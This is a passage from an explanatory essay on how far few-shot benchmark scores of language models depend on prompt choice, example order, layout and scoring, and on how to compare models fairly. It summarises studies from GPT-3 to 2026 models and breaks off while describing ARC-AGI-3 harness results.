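When a model can use information in the prompt that it can't have seen before, the only plausible explanation is that it learned from the prompt. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition once. It learned the word from the definition and didn't need a long list of solved examples.

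A much harder test involves Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. A linguist had written a grammar, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. The models tested couldn't translate Kalamang without this material, but they could to some extent when researchers put it in the prompt, and more material produced better translations. The best result was 44.7 on chrF, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference. A person who had learned from the same material did better.

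Few languages are both well documented and rare online, so researchers have more recently created artificial ones by encrypting passages of Latin or French in a way that keeps the grammar regular. They chose methods that current models could not easily decipher, because a model that recognised the original language would again be relying on its earlier training.

Post-training has made identification easier. *Instruction Induction* (2022) tested identification separately from task performance by showing models a few examples and asking them to write the instruction that fits. It scored each instruction by carrying it out. Across 24 tasks, InstructGPT reached 65.7% of human performance and the original GPT-3 only 9.8%. GPT-3 may well have identified more of the tasks than this suggests, because a model can continue a pattern correctly without being able to describe it.

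Some later base models also seem to need less help with simple tasks. In an informal test of sorting lists of numbers, Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, did about equally well whether the prompt was a plain description, a set of solved examples or something more elaborate.

However, post-training may make it harder to teach a model an unusual rule. According to Pan and colleagues, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* shows that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the ordinary meanings of labels more than its ability to learn new ones. MetaICL may be a related case, since random labels lowered its scores by less than one point. Suppose a company labels complaints "positive" because they contain useful feedback. A post-trained model might recognise that the task involves sentiment but still label the complaints "negative", even with five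 correct examples in the prompt.

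## How much a few-shot score depends on chance and hidden tuning

With GPT-2 and GPT-3, two evaluators who picked different examples and different sensible layouts could get scores tens of points apart. If a shared few-shot prompt took as little skill to write as its defenders think, their scores should have been about the same.

An evaluator who knows this will probably try several prompts and keep the best. To find the best, they need labelled examples beyond those in the prompt, and these extra examples aren't included in the "five" of "five-shot".

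### What the name "few-shot" leaves out

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, point out that researchers use "few-shot learning" for three settings with different amounts of data. For the film and restaurant reviews, they might look like this:

| Setting | Labelled reviews | Labelled data from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True few-shot learning | 5 | none |
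| Tuned few-shot learning | 5 in the prompt and 1,000 for choosing the prompt | none |
| Multi-distribution few-shot learning | 5 | small sets from many tasks |

Perez and colleagues argue that tuned few-shot learning shouldn't count as few-shot learning. Someone with 1,005 labelled reviews could fine-tune a model on all of them, so the tuned prompt should be compared with that fine-tuned model. People with only five labelled reviews, whom few-shot prompting is supposed to help, can't reproduce the tuned prompt's result.

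Tuning of this kind was common. Brown and colleagues had used development data to choose between prompts for GPT-3. OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text, was known for classifying images without any labelled examples. But Perez and colleagues noticed in its published code that the developers had tuned its prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone had added 5% to its accuracy.

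A five-shot prompt can depend on many more than five labelled examples. In *Designing Informative Metrics for Few-Shot Example Selection*, Adiga, Subramanian and Chandrasekaran (2024) had models mark the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. For each test sentence, their program searched a labelled collection for five examples that were similar to it in meaning and length and had a good variety of labels. They used development data to set the weight of each criterion.

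With five fixed examples in its prompt, a model with 125 million weights scored 12.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed names and false alarms. When the program chose the five examples from 30 labelled sentences, the score rose to 18.2. It reached 26.0 with 1,000 sentences to choose from and 29.2 with all 11,079. For GPT-J, the full collection raised the score from 25.9 to 54.7. GPT-4 reached 88.8, only about five points above the best earlier few-shot result, so the hidden data seems to have mattered less for a stronger model.

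### Choosing a prompt with five examples

Perez and colleagues tested how well prompt selection works without the extra data. They used 41 relations from LAMA, a test of factual recall. A prompt for the relation between a person and their place of birth might be "The birthplace of Dante was", which the model should complete with "Florence". The team collected about 12 prompts per relation on average, some written by hand and others paraphrased or taken from Wikipedia. They tested nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, with 82 million to 175 billion weights, and gave each model five solved examples.

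They tried two ways of choosing a prompt using only those five examples. Cross-validation hides one example, puts the other four in the prompt and checks how much probability the model assigns to the hidden answer. It does this for each example in turn and averages the losses:

CV = −(1/5) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other four examples)

Here xᵢ is the question in example i and yᵢ is its answer. The evaluator picks the prompt with the lowest CV.

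The other method, minimum description length, has the model predict the answers one after another. It predicts the first with no solved example in the prompt, the second after seeing the first, and so on:

MDL = −(1/5) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, examples 1 to i − 1)

The name comes from data compression. If a model assigns probability p to an answer, a code based on the model can store that answer in about −log₂ p bits. Suppose the model assigns each of the five correct answers a probability of 1/2 with one prompt and 1/8 with another. Storing the answers would take 5 bits with the first prompt and 15 with the second, so the evaluator would choose the first. This method needs one run of the model for each order of the examples, whereas cross-validation needs five.

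Both results depend on the order of the examples. Five examples can be arranged in 5! = 120 orders, and the team averaged over all of them, so the choice didn't depend on one unlucky order.

Even so, the chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt for a relation 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. Its choice beat the average prompt in only half of the cases. About one time in twenty, it chose a prompt with accuracy 40% below average.

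Some of the shortfall is probably due to luck. Perez and colleagues seem to have identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the same test questions they used to score it. Selecting the best of twelve prompts this way slightly overestimates its accuracy. But this can't explain why the chosen prompts so often did worse than an average one.

Raising the number of examples from 5 to 40 did not clearly improve performance in tests on models with up to 6.7 billion weights. Extra runs of the model also soon stopped helping. Cross-validation was unreliable on three classification tasks, including WiC, even with only three or four prompts to choose from.

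An evaluator who writes one prompt without testing it should expect an average score for that model, but could get a much lower one. An evaluator who wants a tuned prompt can't reliably find it with a handful of examples. Working out which of twelve prompts to use can take hundreds of labels, even though specifying the choice takes very little information.

Few-shot fine-tuning results can also depend on data beyond the stated examples. ADAPET, which fine-tunes a model on 32 examples, led the few-shot results on SuperGLUE when its developers could use validation data to choose its settings. In tests by Perez and colleagues, ADAPET averaged 77.2 with the best settings, 73.9 with randomly chosen ones, and 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples. The last score put it behind two older methods that it had seemed to beat.

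Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and count all the examples that influenced any decision, including the choice of prompt. By this standard, a five-shot prompt chosen using 200 labelled reviews would count as a 205-example method.

### The order of the examples

An evaluator who never compares prompts still has to put the examples in some order. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with all 24 orders of the same four labelled film reviews, two positive and two negative. Accuracy was above 85% with some orders and around 50%, no better than guessing, with others.

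The effect got smaller in larger models, but not on every task. In tests that also varied the choice of examples, the standard deviation on film reviews was 10.7 points for a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights and 0.6 points for the one with 175 billion. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the largest model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. (Cost limited the tests of this model to two sets of examples with 12 orders each.)

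An order of examples that worked well for one model could be useless for another. One order gave 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the next largest. The correlation between how well orders worked on the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights was 0.05. Picking the best order for one of these two models would therefore have been little better than picking at random for the other.

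Lu and colleagues noticed that with most of the bad orders, the models gave nearly every review the same label. They used this to choose an order without any more labelled data. The model first writes some new reviews itself, and the program discards whatever labels it gives them. The program then measures how evenly the model's answers to these reviews are spread for each order, using the entropy

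H = − Σ p(label) log₂ p(label)

where p(label) is the share of reviews that get that label. If a model calls 95% of the reviews positive, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If it calls half of them positive, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, so the program prefers that order.

On film reviews, this method of choosing an order raised the average accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model from 66.8% to 81.8%. The best orders averaged 86.1%. The method relies on the labels being roughly balanced, so it could reject an order that worked well if nearly all the reviews were positive.

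### Biases towards particular labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found the same problem a little earlier. Changing only the order of four film reviews in the prompt moved the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model from 54.3% to 93.4%. In another case, swapping the prompt's only two examples lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

They traced much of this to three biases. GPT-3 tended to repeat the most frequent label in the examples and labels near the end of the prompt. It also favoured words common in ordinary text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, for example, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

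The bias towards recent labels could be the strongest. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the 2.7-billion-parameter model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, though only half were.

Two of these biases could affect the five-shot review prompt at once. Three of its five examples are positive, including the last two, so a model like GPT-3 might answer "positive" to almost anything. The review by someone who wanted to leave early and then forgot the time is positive, so an evaluator would mark that answer correct even if the model had ignored the review.

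Zhao and colleagues found that these biases often shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. For one film-review prompt, GPT-3 labeled far too many reviews positive. Raising the probability required for a "positive" label from the usual 50% to 68% increased accuracy to 94%. The model could already tell the reviews apart, but the 50% threshold was too low for its accuracy score to reflect this.

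Finding the right line normally takes labelled data. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues estimated the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the usual examples. An unbiased model would call it positive and negative with equal probability. Their method, contextual calibration, divides the probability of each label by the one it gets for the empty input:

score(label) = p(label | examples, review) / p(label | examples, "N/A")

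The label with the highest score becomes the answer. With one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it then gives a new review 58% (an invented figure):

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the review | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Review divided by "N/A" | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| The same, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

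Calibration changes the answer from "positive" to "negative", because the 58% probability of "positive" is lower than the probability the model gives that label when there is no review. With two labels, the method amounts to moving the dividing line from 50% to 61.8%.

Brown and colleagues' correction with the cue "Answer:" also removes the bias towards common words, but it can't remove biases that come from the examples, because the correction uses the cue without them.

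With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's average accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics from 61.0% to 85.9%, and reduced the standard deviation across sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibration made little difference where the model was already very accurate. On film reviews with eight examples, the model scored 95.6% without calibration and 95.3% with it.

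Lu and colleagues found that the method raised accuracy on film reviews considerably, but that scores still varied a lot with the order of the examples. An empty input can also introduce a bias. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (2023), the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match perfectly, so the model leans towards saying yes, and calibration then corrects for a bias that the prompt didn't have.

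### The layout of the prompt

Even evaluators who use the same examples in the same order may lay them out differently. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate plausible layouts by changing things like capital letters, colons, spaces, line breaks and the numbering of options, without changing the words. They tested LLaMA-2 models, Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

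In one study, researchers tried ten random prompt layouts for each task and recorded the spread, the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points, and on several tasks it was over 70. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't eliminate it.

In the most extreme example they list, the task was to sort passages into four types of stereotype. A prompt laid out with "passage:" and "answer:" scored 4.3%, and the same prompt without the two colons scored 82.6%. Guessing would score 25%, so with the colons the model must have been consistently choosing wrong labels.

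An evaluator probably could not have avoided this by being careful. Few features of a layout predicted accuracy on their own. When the team made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the scores were in random order. Improving a layout step by step would therefore work badly.

Because the spread compares the best layout with the worst, it makes the problem look larger than a standard deviation would, and it grows as researchers try more layouts. For ten values from a normal distribution, the expected spread is about three standard deviations, so a median spread of 7.5 points would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points. The choice of layout was a moderate source of error for a typical task in 2023, but it could ruin the result on a minority of tasks.

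### Whether the scoring rule creates the sensitivity

Developers now train models on requests in many different wordings, so it would be surprising if a new paraphrase still lowered accuracy by tens of points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. A model may answer correctly with every prompt but phrase some of its answers in ways that a rigid scoring rule doesn't recognise.

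"Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs" tested seven post-trained models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 templates on six benchmarks. When Gemma-2-9B was scored on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, by comparing the probabilities of the options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged them, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

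Using a different model as judge gave almost the same results, and people who checked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judge. On a mathematics test, scores were about as stable when a program that could recognise equivalent expressions replaced the judge.

The team also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates hardly matter, but it also means that at least one template changed the result for about one question in four. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, this happened for almost half. Average accuracy can still stay steady, because a new template can correct about as many answers as it makes wrong.

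The comparison changes more than the scoring. The judge's scores may be steadier partly because a model that writes out its answer can reason first.

An experiment from the same month seems to suggest the opposite. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples in the prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with a question mark. On another test, a Llama model with 70 billion weights was more sensitive to the separator than the one with 8 billion.

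The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues used paraphrases that a person might plausibly write, while few people would separate examples with a question mark. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all 30 separator characters, so most of them must have lowered its score far less than the worst one did. A line break, which most evaluators use, was among the best choices for the open models. Naming the separator in the prompt also helped, adding 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

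Su and colleagues built their tests on the software behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores answers by fixed rules. Some of the lost points may therefore come from answers that the software failed to parse. Having a judge mark the same outputs would show how many.

Sclar and colleagues' results suggest that the scoring rule only partly explains the sensitivity to layout. One small layout change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when they checked whether the output began with the right answer, and in 11% of cases when they compared probabilities. Matching text was the less stable rule in these older models, whereas for Gemma-2 comparing probabilities was the unstable one.

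*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) proposes measuring separately how much a model's accuracy and its share of readable answers vary between output formats. If both fall together, the problem is probably the form of the answers. Across 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models, sensitivity to format differed sharply between models.

### How large the effect is on newer models

The order of the examples still matters in models from 2024 and 2025, but much less than it did in GPT-2. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models with up to 27 billion weights, as well as GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the examples changed.

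For GPT-5 nano, the figures were 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for examples. Part of this may be variation between runs, since reasoning models usually sample their answers at random. The team didn't test the full GPT-5. The paper's references credit the 2021 study by Lu and colleagues to the wrong people, so the paper may not have been prepared very carefully.

Li and colleagues found good orders for a prompt's examples by testing up to 128 orders on held-out data, but they needed about 250 labelled examples before the results levelled off. An order that worked well on one mathematics test was no better than average on another. These results agree with Perez and colleagues' 2021 finding that a better prompt usually exists, but finding it takes far more labelled data than the prompt contains.

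Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with several open-weight ones. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, for the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the six tests:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases | Average |
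|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the strongest models are about as sensitive to prompts as smaller ones. The table supports this for typos, but evaluators don't normally add typos to a few-shot prompt. They do choose its layout and wording, so the other columns are more relevant. Adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points and the two strongest models' scores by less than two. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score more than the other models' scores, but the team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it might be steadier if it could reason for longer.

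The prompts in this table had no solved examples. Romanou and colleagues report that extra characters did more harm in few-shot prompts, with a loss of up to 27%.

They also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from the prompts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

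A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the second term. For some models, this term was up to half of the total. Because the team ran each prompt only once, the term also includes any randomness in the model's output, so it is only an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes sensitivity to prompts as a well-documented problem and reviews ways of reducing it. Its examples include a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. There is no comparable evidence that ordinary prompts produce such gaps in the strongest recent models.

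nost's description of few-shot scores as "vastly unreliable" was reasonable in 2021, at least for the smaller GPT-3 models. With a good recent model, a plain layout and a scoring method that reads the whole answer, the choice between sensible prompts seems to change a score by a few points. This estimate is uncertain, because nobody in these studies varied the order and layout of few-shot examples on the full GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, and developers have released stronger models since.

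Few-shot scores with an error of that size can still separate a weak model from a strong one, but many published comparisons depend on smaller differences. If the choice of prompt gives each of two models' scores a standard deviation of 2 points, and a good prompt for one model isn't especially good for the other, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A three-point lead with a single few-shot prompt could then easily be luck.

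## Which procedure compares different models fairly

Suppose model A scores 60% with a shared few-shot prompt and 62% with its best known prompt, while model B scores 40% and 75%. A leads by 20 points if both models get the shared prompt, and B leads by 13 if each gets its best known prompt.

The better choice depends on how someone will use the model. For a person who types a single ordinary question and accepts the answer, the shared-prompt scores of 60% and 40% are the better guide. A company with many documents can afford to tune. With its best prompt, B makes 15 fewer mistakes per hundred documents than A makes with the shared one. If tuning costs $2,000 and each mistake costs ten cents to fix, the company recovers the money after about 133,000 documents. If it spent the same $2,000 on a better prompt for A, it would need a million documents to recover the money. B's score of 75% with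 its best prompt is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

Giving both models the same tuning effort is harder than giving them the same prompt, because effort could mean trial runs, labelled examples, money or an expert's time. Finding B's best prompt might take a hundred attempts. If both models got only five, B might reach 50%, and A would still lead.

Evaluators have four main procedures to choose from:

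| Procedure | What every model gets | What can still differ | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | The same text | How well the text suits the model | None |
| Many shared prompts | The same set of texts | How well the set suits the model | Up to one full test per prompt |
| A prompt optimised for each model | The same search method and budget | The final prompt, and how much the search helps | Labelled examples and a search for each pairing of model and task |
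| Training before the test | The same training procedure | How much each model gains from it | Training runs, usually labelled examples, and the means to train each model |

### Averaging over many prompts

The smallest departure from a shared prompt is to use several of them. The evaluator runs each model with K prompts and reports the average,

S(m) = (1/K) Σₖ s(m, k)

where s(m, k) is the accuracy of model m with prompt k. The spread of the K scores shows how much the wording matters.

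Averaging makes close comparisons more reliable. In the earlier example, where a three-point lead could easily be luck, averaging over ten prompts would cut the standard deviation of the difference from 2.8 points to about 0.9. The lead would then be more than three standard deviations. (The limited number of test questions causes a separate error, which more prompts don't remove.)

Mizrahi and colleagues showed in 2024 that both scores and rankings shift between instructions that mean the same thing, as Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. *The language of prompting* (2023) tested instructions without examples on six datasets and reached a similar conclusion. Prompts generally transferred poorly between datasets, even for the same model, and worse between models. Complicated sentences and rare synonyms often scored higher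 than simpler wording, so an evaluator can't assume that the plainest prompt gives a typical score. Prompts may transfer better between newer models. GEPA, the automatic search program, tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B, and most of the gain carried over to GPT-4.1 Mini.

Running 20 prompts on 1,000 questions takes 20,000 runs per model. An evaluator who only wants the average score across prompts can instead pick one of the 20 prompts at random for each question. This estimates the same average with 1,000 runs. However, each prompt gets only about 50 questions, so the scores for individual prompts are imprecise. At 70% accuracy, each has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

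To estimate the spread as well, the evaluator can try each question with, say, three of the 20 prompts and fit a statistical model of a kind that psychologists use for exams:

log(π / (1 − π)) = a(k) − d(q)

Here π is the probability that the language model answers question q correctly with prompt k, a(k) measures how well the prompt works, and d(q) measures how hard the question is. Fitting all the results together corrects for some prompts getting harder questions by chance. It takes 3,000 runs instead of 20,000. But the formula assumes that a good prompt helps with every question. Hua and colleagues found that averages could stay steady while answers to individual questions switched between right and wrong, so the estimates for single prompts may be less accurate than the fit suggests.

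Averaging favours models that work with almost any prompt. If B scores 75% with one of the 20 prompts and 40% with the others, its average is just under 42%. This is a fair estimate for someone who will write one sensible prompt and keep it, but it understates what B could do for a company that tries all 20.

### A separate search for each model

Aali and colleagues tested how a leaderboard changes when each model gets its own prompt. They used six models and seven benchmarks, three of general reasoning and four of medicine. They started from a configuration that has no examples and doesn't ask for reasoning. HELM, the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, commonly reports results with this configuration.

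One alternative was a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. In two others, a program searched for a better prompt for each model and benchmark. The simpler program, BFRS, collected the model's correct solutions, tried 16 random sets of up to three of them as examples, and kept the set that did best on validation questions. MIPROv2 also searched for better instructions, and ran 13 trials. Neither program had access to the test questions, and HELM's software scored all the answers.

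The scores below are averages over the seven benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | HELM's prompt | Reasoning, no examples | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

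The models rank in the same order in all four columns, but the gap between the top and bottom models shrank from 23 points with HELM's prompt to 13 with MIPROv2.

The models' ranking was less stable on individual benchmarks, changing on five of the seven when Aali and colleagues gave each model its best-performing prompt. Some of these changes mean little. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt but trailed it 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts. The margin of error on each score was about three points, so the two models could be equally good.

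MedCalc-Bench, which requires the model to calculate a medical value from a patient's notes, is a clearer case. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 21.0%. When the prompt asked for reasoning, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%. This is probably because o3 Mini is a reasoning model and works through a problem whether or not the prompt asks it to. With HELM's prompt, only o3 Mini worked out the answer before giving it, even though both models got the same text.

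The smallest model gained the most. Qwen3 4B trailed Llama 3.3 70B by 20 points on MMLU-Pro with HELM's prompt but matched it with the best prompts, although Llama has about 18 times as many weights. The same happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MedCalc-Bench.

Asking for reasoning produced most of these gains. Averaged over models and benchmarks, scores rose from 60.5% with HELM's prompt to 66.2% with a request for reasoning, and the two search programs raised them only to 66.3%. An evaluator could therefore have added a request for reasoning to one prompt shared by all six models and lost almost nothing on average compared with the search programs.

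This may not hold for tasks that are harder to describe. Most of the seven benchmarks consist of short questions with definite answers, whereas GEPA's largest gain came from a system whose original prompt barely described its task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, a prompt search did help Qwen3 4B, which scored 75.3% with a request for reasoning and 78.8% with MIPROv2's prompt.

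Models that received the same prompt tuning also ranked differently depending on the search program. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o by 75.4% to 71.1% when BFRS chose both models' prompts, but lost by 73.2% to 69.5% when GEPA chose them.

A search can also fail for one model and succeed for the rest. MIPROv2's prompt for Llama on MMLU-Pro scored 56.5%, eight points below the prompt it was meant to improve. MIPROv2 had only 35 examples to build prompts from and another 35 to test them on. Aali and colleagues ran each search once, so we don't know how often this would happen. They also seem to have picked each model's best prompt by its score on the test, which would make the tuned scores slightly too high.

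Cost is not much of an obstacle on benchmarks like these. The most expensive search cost less than $10. At that price, searching for a prompt for each of the 1,260 pairings of model and scenario in the original HELM would have cost at most $12,600, a third of what Liang and colleagues paid in fees for commercial models. However, the examples that the search programs put in the prompt lengthen every later query by more than 1,700 tokens on average, while the whole prompt that asked for reasoning added only 164.

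Aali and colleagues warn that developers could use per-model prompts to game leaderboards unless evaluators standardise the kinds of prompt they allow, publish the search budget or summarise results over several prompts. Without such safeguards, a developer could spend much longer tuning prompts for its own model than for a competitor's.

### Whether examples stay neutral after post-training

A post-trained model can usually infer the task and the answer format from a sentence of instructions, so examples may add little. They could also lower its performance, for instance if they show only final answers and the model would otherwise have reasoned first.

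The figures from Aali and colleagues suggest that examples made little difference once the prompt asked for reasoning. Adding the examples chosen by BFRS changed the six models' averages by between −0.1 and +1.3 points, with Qwen3 4B gaining the most. o3 Mini, the reasoning model, scored 73.2% with a prompt that had neither examples nor a request for reasoning, and 73.1% with BFRS. Its score fell on four benchmarks and rose on three, by less than two points each time.

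So examples don't necessarily hurt a reasoning model. But these results can't show that shared examples are neutral, because the program selected each model's examples from that model's own correct solutions. Five examples from another source might suit some models better than others. o3 Mini is also an early reasoning model, from January 2025, and its successors may respond differently.

Examples without reasoning seem to make comparisons much less fair, because they lower some models' scores more than others'. On MedCalc-Bench, Aali and colleagues compared three prompts that asked for reasoning, some with solved examples, with matching versions that didn't. Qwen3 4B averaged 21.7% with reasoning and 8.7% without it, while GPT-4o averaged 26.8% and 19.9%. An evaluator who gave both models question-and-answer pairs without reasoning would therefore underrate Qwen3 4B by about 13 points and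 GPT-4o by about seven.

Base models need examples, as GPT-3 did on WebQuestions, while post-trained models seem to gain or lose very little from them. This is a good reason to keep examples in a test of both kinds of model, as long as the examples contain reasoning where the task needs it. Without examples, the test would partly measure which models had received post-training.

A few examples may not be enough, however. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, a blog post for the AI company Aleph Alpha, Erkan describes base models that scored near zero on many benchmarks even with three examples. In one illustration, where the prompt contained no examples, a base model correctly worked out that a girl had 16 seashells, then repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. The scoring program required the answer to follow four hash signs and marked the whole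 reply wrong.

Much of this comes from strict scoring. If the program had cut off the reply where the model started to repeat the question, it could have found the 16. The base models that Gu and colleagues tested did well with five examples when the evaluators compared the probabilities of answer letters. Erkan accepts that such methods work for multiple-choice questions but argues that they fail on open-ended ones, where a reply may contain several possible answers.

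### Training every model before the test

Erkan recommends a very short round of training for every model. The evaluator freezes the weights and trains a soft prompt of ten vectors for 80 steps on the benchmark's own training questions. This takes about a minute and a half for a model with seven billion weights. The training is meant to be long enough for the model to pick up the answer format but too short for it to learn anything about the subject.

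To check this, the researchers measured format and knowledge separately. For open-ended questions, a second language model judged whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the reply and whether the reply had the right format. During the 80 steps, the share of replies in the right format rose to between 90 and 100%, while the share with the right answer stayed flat. Multiple-choice questions needed only about 40 steps.

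The researchers also checked whether the tuned base models ranked in the same order as their post-trained versions. This matters to a developer who wants to know which of several base models will turn out best without paying to post-train them all. They counted the swaps between neighbouring models needed to turn one ranking into the other. One ranking from ordinary prompting was about 11 swaps away from the post-trained ranking. Where ordinary prompting seemed to agree with the post-trained ranking, the agreement was largely accidental, because many base models scored near zero and the sorting program put tied models in alphabetical order.

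With the soft prompts, base models scored much closer to their post-trained versions, and Erkan reports that the ranking of the base models strongly predicted the ranking after post-training. The post summarises a paper by the same company, so independent tests would be useful. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so an outside evaluator can't use it to compare an open-weight model with one that is available only through a company's servers.

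Besides differences in format, differences in earlier training are a reason to train every model before the test. One developer may have trained its model on many problems that resemble the test, while another has not. The first model would then do well on that test without being better at the underlying skill. Training every model on the same kind of problem before the test should reduce this advantage. Researchers call this procedure train-before-test.

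One sign that the procedure works would be closer agreement between tests of similar skills. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, although both consist of mathematics problems. Earlier work had shown that ordinary training on labelled examples brings such rankings closer together. In the 2026 paper, reinforcement learning at test time had a similar effect without any training data, and on a reasoning benchmark it was more stable than ordinary training. The method was meant to leave rankings unchanged where they already agreed. The researchers also checked it on held-out test sets, since a model might overfit to the questions it practises on.

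Better agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the new ranking is right. Training could also make rankings agree by removing real differences between models. If it brought every model close to the limit set by its size, for example, both tests would rank the models by size. Someone who wants to use a model without further training may also not care why it is good at mathematics problems, because familiarity with such problems is part of what makes the model useful to them.

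Small experiments can't settle whether training changes how models rank. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on film reviews with three models of GPT-2's generation. Both procedures put the models in the same order, but with five examples in the prompt, accuracy on 200 reviews ranged only from 48.5% to 53.5%, as we would expect if all three were guessing. Fine-tuning reached 82% to 87%. The paper reports fine-tuning on the same five reviews, but the gain is so large for five examples that someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

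### Two harnesses for one agent

When evaluators test agents, they choose a harness as well as a prompt. The harness is the software that supplies the model with its prompts, tools and memory as it works. Using the same harness for every model raises much the same problem as using the same prompt.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the goal and the rules by playing, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for the same model on the same games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's developer designed for it. For GPT-6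 Astra, these features kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the conversation when it grew long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The table gives the results for each setting of how much the model reasons:

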